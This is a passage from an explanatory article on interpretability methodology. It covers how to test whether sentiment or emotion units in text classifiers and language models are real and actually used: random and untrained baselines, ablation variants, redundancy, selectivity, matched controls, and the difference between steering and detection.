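The test is also slightly ambiguous. A person who reads a complaint followed by "Wonderful" might take the last word as sarcasm or as a real change of mind. And if the sentiment unit tracks local sentiment, as Radford and colleagues suggested, its activation should jump at "Wonderful". A jump is therefore evidence against the label "sentiment of the whole review", but not against "sentiment of the last few words".

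More importantly, these classifiers used every unit, so the table doesn't show how much the sentiment unit's value changed. A test of the unit would record its value before and after the word is added. It would also use a neutral word such as "Tuesday" as a control, and try "Wonderful" at the beginning as well as the end.

### What a label has to beat

A unit's score means little until we know what score we could get without a sentiment unit. Several useful comparisons each rule out a different explanation for the score.

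Shuffling the sentiment labels shows how well the best unit would do by chance. With five positive and five negative sentences, a unit unrelated to sentiment has a 2 in 252 chance of separating them perfectly in either direction. Among 4,096 such units, we would expect more than 30 to succeed. With ten sentences of each kind, the chance that even one unit succeeds falls to about 4%, if the units are independent. In practice, units are correlated, so it is better to shuffle the labels many times and find the best unit each time. However, a unit that responds only to praise words would still easily beat the shuffled results, because shuffling also breaks the link between those words and the labels.

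Comparing the unit with others from the same network shows whether it is special. It is best to choose the unit on one set of texts and make the comparison on another, since a unit found by search usually looks better on the texts used to find it. Comparing the unit with random directions shows whether an arbitrary combination of units would do as well, which was true of the patterns Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

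Random baselines have done surprisingly well against sparse autoencoders too. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had restricted the features' directions or activation patterns to random values:

| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
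| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In artificial data with known true features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the true features.

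The last comparison is with an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random models, especially larger ones. They fell almost to chance only in a control where a word's input vector changed every time the word appeared.

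The similarity may arise because even a random network receives the same input each time the word "wonderful" appears, so something inside it can respond consistently to that word. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer, while features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens. An untrained classifier could therefore contain a unit that responds to "wonderful" and predicts sentiment better than chance. It is much less likely to contain one that handles "not bad" correctly, so comparisons with untrained networks are most informative when the test includes negation and sentiment expressed without sentiment words.

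### Labels for the units of a news classifier

In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) tried to label every unit in one layer of a text classifier and then test the labels on new sentences. The classifier is an LSTM that sorts AG News articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology with 90% accuracy. It has a layer of 64 ReLU units just before the output.

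For each unit, the researchers compared articles that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum with articles that activated it to less than 20%. They took words that were typical of the high group but not the low group, converted them to nouns in the dictionary database WordNet, and used these as the unit's label. Eleven units were never active or produced no usable nouns. For each of the other 53, GPT-4 wrote 20 sentences containing the labelled concepts and 20 without them, and the researchers used half of each set in two rounds of testing.

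A label passed if at least eight of the ten target sentences raised the unit's activation above 80% of its maximum. The researchers report that 31 labels passed the first round and 25 of those passed the second. For 23 of the 25, activations were also significantly higher on target sentences than on the others. Repeating the test on new sentences was a good precaution because ten sentences give only a rough estimate. If a unit exceeded the threshold on 70% of target sentences in general, its label would pass a single round about 38% of the time.

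The pass mark sets a minimum for recall but no limit on false alarms. One of the units labelled "company, institution" fired on 80% of target sentences and 40% of other sentences in the second round. If its concept occurred in a quarter of articles, which is each class's share of AG News, its precision would be only 40%. With the typical rates of 90% and 10%, precision would be 75%.

The reported z-scores also conflict with the reported percentages. For 20 of the 25 units, the z-score is −3.7796, which is the value for ten sentences of each kind when every target sentence has a higher activation than every non-target sentence. But 15 of those 20 units failed to fire on at least one target sentence and fired on at least one non-target sentence, so they could not have separated the two kinds perfectly. At least one set of figures must come from a different calculation than the paper describes.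 The percentages still suggest that most of the units are selective.

It is less clear what the units are selective for. Seven of the 25 have labels made up of "Iraq", "Baghdad" and "Gaza Strip", and several others share "software", "code" and "internet". These labels closely match the world and technology classes. If a unit responds to world news in general, it will fire on sentences about Baghdad and rarely on sentences about football, so the test would confirm a label that is too narrow. The non-target sentences would be better if they included world news from elsewhere, such as an election in Brazil. It would also help to test each label on the other units, because a label that fits seven units equally well doesn't identify what any one of them contributes.

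## Testing whether the classifier relies on the unit

A classifier may not use a unit even if the unit responds only to sentiment. To test for reliance, researchers change the unit's activation and measure the effect on the class scores. When interpreting the results, it is easy to mistake several other facts about a unit for reliance.

### Readable, sufficient, necessary and used

Sentiment is readable from a unit if the unit's activation predicts it better than chance. The unit is sufficient if a classifier trained on it alone is about as accurate as one trained on every unit. It is necessary if a classifier trained on the rest is clearly less accurate than one trained on every unit. The trained classifier relies on the unit if changing the unit's activation within its normal range, with the weights fixed, changes the classifier's scores.

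Three invented units show how these facts come apart:

| Unit | Readable | Sufficient | Necessary | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks sentiment perfectly but has outgoing weights of zero | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One of two identical sentiment units, both with large weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The only unit that registers "not" | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The last unit detects "not" in an earlier layer of a classifier for the phrases "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", which appear in equal numbers. Half of the phrases with "not" are favourable, and so are half of those without it, so the unit doesn't predict sentiment by itself. But if the unit were removed, the classifier would treat "not good" as "good" and "not bad" as "bad", and would get half the phrases wrong.

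Sentiment can be read from the 2017 sentiment unit, and that unit alone is nearly enough to classify it. But Donnelly and Roegiest retrained classifiers without the unit and showed that it isn't necessary. The original logistic regression did use it, because a unit with a large weight and a varying activation must affect the score. For units in earlier layers, it usually takes an experiment to find out whether the classifier uses them.

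A model can also hold information about the correct label that it doesn't fully use in its answers. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, had the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct label tweets as positive or negative, and it was right 85.88% of the time. They then trained a classifier on how strongly the model preferred "positive" to "negative", together with eight emotion scores, such as joy and anger, computed from one of the language model's middle layers. This classifier reached 92.14%. With the preference alone it stayed at 85.88%, and with random features in place of the emotion scores it averaged 86.93%. Some of the information in the emotion scores was probably specific to tweets, since the scores added only about half a percentage point when the researchers applied the same classifiers to Amazon reviews.

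### Ablation by zero, by the mean and by another text's value

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the text. The result can depend on which value is used. Suppose a ReLU unit has an activation of 6 on favourable reviews and 4 on unfavourable ones. The unit adds its activation to the log-odds of the positive class, and the rest of the classifier always subtracts 5.

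| Activation replaced by | Log-odds, favourable review | Log-odds, unfavourable review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original classifier) | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | −5 | −5 |
| The unit's mean, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The value from an unfavourable review, 4 | −1 | −1 |
| The value from a favourable review, 6 | 1 | 1 |

Setting the unit's activation to zero makes the classifier label every review negative with 99% confidence. This test greatly exaggerates the unit's role, because the unit never outputs zero on a real review and the rest of the classifier learned its weights with nonzero activations from it. Zeroing a unit whose activation is 5 on every review would have the same effect, although that unit carries no information. Replacing its activation with its mean would correctly leave the predictions unchanged.

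Zero is a normal value for a ReLU unit that is inactive on many reviews. A sigmoid unit can get close to zero but never reaches it. Zero is in the middle of a tanh unit's range but may still be unusual. If a two-pole sentiment unit has activations near 0.8 or −0.8 on almost every review, zero and the mean both fall in the gap between those values.

Copying the unit's activation from a randomly chosen review avoids this problem, because the unit then takes only values that really occur. One repeats this many times and averages the results. The combination of activations can still be abnormal, for instance if this unit indicates strong praise while every other unit indicates a complaint.

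### Swapping values and setting levels

A more specific test swaps the unit's value between two matched texts. Take "The battery lasts two days" and "The battery lasts two minutes". Suppose a classifier gives them log-odds of 2.0 and −1.6. We run the classifier on the first text but insert the unit's activation from the second, and the log-odds fall to 1.1. The share of the difference that this unit accounts for is

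share = (log-odds after the swap − original log-odds) / (log-odds of the other text − original log-odds)

which here is (1.1 − 2.0)/(−1.6 − 2.0), or 0.25. In the last hidden layer, the shares of all the units add up to 1. In earlier layers they may not, because later units can respond to combinations, and swapping in the opposite direction can give a different share. A swap between two favourable texts about different products is a useful control, since it should change little if the unit carries only sentiment.

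One can also set the unit to several levels, such as −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and plot the log-odds against the level to get a dose-response curve. For a unit in the last layer, the curve is always a straight line whose slope is the difference between the outgoing weights, so reading the weights gives the same information. For an earlier unit, the curve can flatten or reverse. The levels should stay within the range that the unit covers on real text, because an effect that appears only at ten times the unit's highest normal activation doesn't affect ordinary predictions.

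A smooth dose-response curve is weak evidence by itself. Khan and colleagues pushed the activations of their model along various directions, by 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the activations' length. They measured how far this moved the model's preference for "positive" over "negative" on SST sentences:

| Direction | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, from labelled reviews | 0.237 | 0.593 | 1.185 |
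| Pleasant minus unpleasant emotions, filtered | 0.160 | 0.400 | 0.799 |
| Pleasant minus unpleasant emotions, unfiltered | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.101 |
| Largest effect among 50 random directions | 0.043 | 0.110 | 0.219 |
| Median effect of the random directions | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.042 |

The filtering removed a pattern common in neutral text. In every row, including those for random directions, the effect grows about fivefold from the smallest push to the largest, so the useful comparison is between rows. The filtered emotion direction had almost four times the effect of the strongest random direction, while the unfiltered one had less than half.

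### When two units carry the same signal

In the earlier example of two identical units, A and B, the classifier gave A all the weight. Suppose instead that it gives each a weight of 1, adds the two contributions and predicts positive if the total is above zero. Both activations are again +1 on favourable reviews and −1 on unfavourable ones. If we treat the total as log-odds, a favourable review gives:

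| Classifier | Score | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.88 |
| A removed, B's weight unchanged | 1 | 0.73 |
| A removed, classifier retrained | 2 | 0.88 |
| A and B both removed | 0 | 0.50 |

Removing A halves every review's score from 2h to h, where h is the activation the two units share. This never changes the score's sign, so the predictions stay the same. Retraining without A doubles B's weight to 2 and restores the original scores. With a penalty on large weights, B's weight would not quite double. Accuracy is unchanged both times, even though A supplied half of every score in the original classifier.

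Accuracy doesn't reflect the change because it depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. The margin, meaning the log-odds of the correct class, drops from 2 to 1 when we remove A without retraining. In a real classifier, some reviews would also cross the threshold. For example, if other units contribute −1.5 on a favourable review, removing A lowers the total from 0.5 to −0.5. The number of reviews that cross depends on how many lie near the threshold, so it is a poor measure of how much the unit contributes.

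Margins can miss redundancy too. Suppose a later part of the network adds the activations of A and B and caps the sum at 1. If both activations are at least 1 on a favourable review, removing either unit leaves the result at 1, while removing both reduces it to zero. Only removing both shows that the classifier depends on the pair. Testing every pair is rarely practical, since 4,096 units form about 8.4 million pairs. A method that needs less computation is to rank the units by how closely their activations follow A's, remove them cumulatively in that order, and compare the result with removing random groups of the same size.

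### Early erasure experiments

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied ablation to many parts of language classifiers, from input words to hidden units. They set one part to zero, kept the weights fixed and calculated

importance = average of (loss after erasure − loss before) / loss before

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the published scores fit this version.) Because the change is relative, the score is very sensitive to how confident the classifier was. A fall in the correct label's probability from 0.99 to 0.35 gives a score above 100, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives only 1.4.

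In one set of experiments, Li and colleagues trained small networks to predict properties of single words, including sentiment, from word vectors of 50 numbers each. With GloVe, a popular set of vectors, the 31st number dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, the 26th became dominant, and when they removed both, importance spread over many of the others. This is the redundancy problem in real networks, and it occurred with no lasting loss of accuracy. On sentiment, accuracy was 85.7% at first, 81.8% without the 31st number and 86.0% with both removed. The drop amounts to about 17 of the 446 test words, and since it vanished when the researchers removed more information, it may only reflect variation between training runs.

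The size of each number correlated with how common a word is, which was apparently useful for many tasks. Neither number detected sentiment, so a large ablation effect on a sentiment task can come from something that doesn't represent sentiment.

Li and colleagues erased words instead of units when they studied the sentiment of whole sentences. The word "wonderful" had an importance score of 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM and 0.7 in a plain recurrent network. These scores show which words the classifiers relied on, but not which hidden units carried the information.

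### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues took up this question for image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (average for its top class − average for the others) / (sum of these two averages)

A unit that averages 3 on favourable reviews and 1 on unfavourable ones would score 0.5. The formula suits only activations that are never negative. If a unit averages 0.8 on favourable reviews and −0.8 on unfavourable ones, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

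*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that the 2018 study, using single-unit ablation and other methods, found that greater unit selectivity was not associated with better performance on new images and was sometimes associated with worse performance. It also describes conflicting results from later work. One group confirmed the finding when it removed units one at a time, but its cumulative ablations suggested that selectivity helps. Another found that removing a selective unit lowered accuracy on particular classes, but gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged. An ablation could likewise make a sentiment classifier better at recognising complaints and worse at recognising praise without changing its overall accuracy, so accuracy for each class is more informative than the total.

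Leavitt and Morcos argue that redundancy can make single-unit ablation misleading. They instead added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized selectivity in the units, and trained 20 networks for each setting. In one image classifier, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two percentage points. In another, they could cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two points. Increasing selectivity made the networks perform worse.

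Image networks evidently don't need to develop highly selective units to classify well, but that doesn't establish whether a trained network uses the ones it has. A text classifier could rely heavily on a sentiment unit even if retraining could produce an equally good classifier without one.

### Emotion neurons in recent language models

Most recent ablation studies examine specific emotions and remove large groups of neurons. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of Llama 3.1 on nearly 300,000 synthetic dialogues, each written to convey one of six emotions. They selected the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on particular emotions. In the smaller model, masking the 1,598 disgust neurons reduced accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. But masking the happiness neurons barely affected accuracy on happiness,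 and masking the anger neurons slightly improved accuracy on anger. In the larger model, masking barely affected accuracy on disgust but reduced accuracy on surprise from 93.17% to 73.83%.

These drops are large, but accuracy on dialogues that convey disgust measures recall, which would also drop if masking made the model less likely to answer "disgust" to any dialogue. Counting how often the model wrongly answers "disgust" on the other dialogues would help show whether this explains the drops.

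Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, used the smaller of these models and a very similar way of choosing neurons, but tested on a different set of dialogues. Their results were quite different. The table shows the change in accuracy on each emotion, in percentage points:

| Method | Happiness | Sadness | Anger | Fear | Surprise | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
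| Zero | +5.46 | +4.32 | +7.92 | +1.22 | −2.85 | +3.47 |
| Mean of other neurons | +6.79 | −1.13 | +5.84 | +5.37 | −3.59 | +5.62 |
| Adaptive masking | −9.25 | −8.63 | −10.14 | −7.85 | −11.42 | −14.26 |

Setting the disgust neurons to zero raised accuracy by 3 points here, whereas masking lowered it by 59 points in the earlier study. So even within one model, the effect of removing "disgust neurons" depends heavily on the texts and other details of the experiment.

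For the second row, Zheng and colleagues replaced each activation with the average activation of the other neurons in the layer, which is not the usual form of mean ablation. If a neuron normally has an activation of 5 and the others average 0.1, this replacement is almost the same as setting the neuron to zero.

Adaptive masking weakens the neurons' activations rather than removing them, and selects neurons by how much their average activation differs between target and other sentences. If accuracy on a development set didn't fall, the researchers made the selection stricter and the masking stronger. A search that continues until accuracy falls will probably find settings that lower it. The harm did carry over to new test data, including other datasets, so it isn't specific to the development set. But masking random neurons might do similar harm after the same search, and without that comparison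 it is hard to attribute the effect to emotion.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, found a direction for each emotion in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then ranked neurons by how much they contributed to it. Zeroing the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply reduced the emotion score, and zeroing up to 128 made little further difference. Zeroing random sets of neurons had almost no effect, averaged over 10 draws.

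However, the emotion score is the model's position along the same directions that the researchers used to choose the neurons. Removing the neurons that contribute most to this score is almost certain to lower it more than removing random ones. The ablation therefore shows that a few neurons account for much of the score, but not that the model's text becomes less emotional without them.

Wang and colleagues have better evidence that the components can influence text. They boosted a set of neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) while the model replied to everyday scenarios without being told to be emotional. A second model classified 99.65% of the replies as expressing the intended emotion. Each set contained several hundred components, so the result is only weak evidence about any one neuron.

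### Choosing fair comparisons

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, show how much the choice of comparison matters. They studied three models that recognise emotions in speech, and set 0.5% of the neurons to zero. The table gives the average change in accuracy for one of the models, Audio Flamingo 3, in percentage points:

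| Neurons set to zero | Target emotion | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Active most often on the target emotion | −34.62 | −35.30 |
| Activity rate differs most from its average over emotions | −15.17 | −1.96 |
| Largest lead in activity rate over the next emotion | −14.63 | +0.70 |

Disabling random sets of neurons of the same size changed accuracy by only −0.13 points, averaged over five draws. Disabling the neurons in the first row did the same damage to every emotion, probably because neurons that are active most of the time serve many purposes. Compared only with the random sets, they would have looked like the most important emotion neurons, so checking the other emotions was essential. The other two methods found neurons with a much more specific effect, and the pattern was similar in all three models.

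The random sets in this study matched the target neurons only in number. Better controls would also match how strongly and how often the neurons are active, and the size of their outgoing weights. Suppose a sentiment unit in a classifier's last layer has activations of 0.8 on favourable reviews and −0.8 on unfavourable ones, with a mean of zero, and its weight to the positive class exceeds its weight to the negative class by 2. Replacing its activation with the mean lowers the log-odds of the correct class by 1.6 on every review. Doing the same to a matched unit unrelated to sentiment also changes these log-odds by 1.6, but raises them on half the reviews and lowers them on the other half, so their average stays the same. The size of the intervention can't explain this difference, because it is the same for both units.

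Khan and colleagues measured how much the size of an intervention can affect the result. When they removed all their emotion directions from the activations, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on tweets fell by 9.33 points, compared with 0.78 for an equal number of random directions. But removing the emotion directions also changed the activations about six times as much, measured by squared length. When the researchers scaled the removal down to match the random one, it lowered accuracy by 2.39 points more than removing random directions did. In a larger model, the extra loss was 1.10 points. On SST sentences, it was 0.66 and 0.57 points for the two models, neither statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Scaling down leaves part of the emotion signal in place, so the matched figures understate the effect of removing all of it. Still, most of the original gap could have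 come from the size of the change.

Tests on unrelated tasks serve the same purpose as tests on other emotions. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 10 points on both sentiment and news topics, the unit probably does something more general than detect sentiment. For language models, an obvious check is to measure prediction error on ordinary text, as Haider and colleagues did for their range-based interventions.

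Finally, testing one trained network gives only a single case. The studies of Wang, Zhao and Khan randomly vary the control neurons or directions within the same models, so they don't show whether a retrained model would behave the same way. Training a small sentiment classifier 20 times takes little compute, but one has to repeat the whole search in each network because unit 31 in one run has no particular relation to unit 31 in the next.

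### Why successful steering is not proof of detection

Steering means setting or boosting a unit's activation to push the output in a chosen direction. It tests the connection from the unit to the output, whereas a detector also needs a connection from the sentiment of the text to the unit. Three last-layer units show the difference:

| Unit | Activation, favourable reviews | Activation, unfavourable reviews | Positive-minus-negative weight | Effect of raising the activation by 1 | Contribution to the gap between the two kinds of review |
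|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent unit with a large weight | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sentiment unit with no weight | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentiment unit in use | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

The silent unit is by far the best for steering, but it plays no part in distinguishing real reviews. A unit can also be active in ordinary use but respond to something other than sentiment. If reviewers who received a free sample usually write favourable reviews, a classifier may learn a unit for "free sample" with a large positive weight. Boosting that unit would make any review look favourable to the classifier, just as boosting a sentiment unit would.

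Khan and colleagues draw the same distinction about their own steering results, which they say show that the model is sensitive to these directions, not that it normally relies on them. The same limit applies to the reviews that Radford and colleagues generated with the 2017 unit held fixed, although the unit's activations on real reviews are separate evidence that it responds to sentiment. Swapping the unit's values between matched texts is closer to ordinary use, because it changes the unit by exactly as much as the difference between the texts does.

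A model may also rely on a unit even when steering with it fails. When Wang and colleagues repeated their work on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding emotion directions produced happiness and surprise in more than 92% of replies, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust in fewer than 5%. Yet when prompted to express any of the six emotions, the model succeeded 84% to 96% of the time. The researchers suspect that safety training made it harder to steer towards negative emotions.
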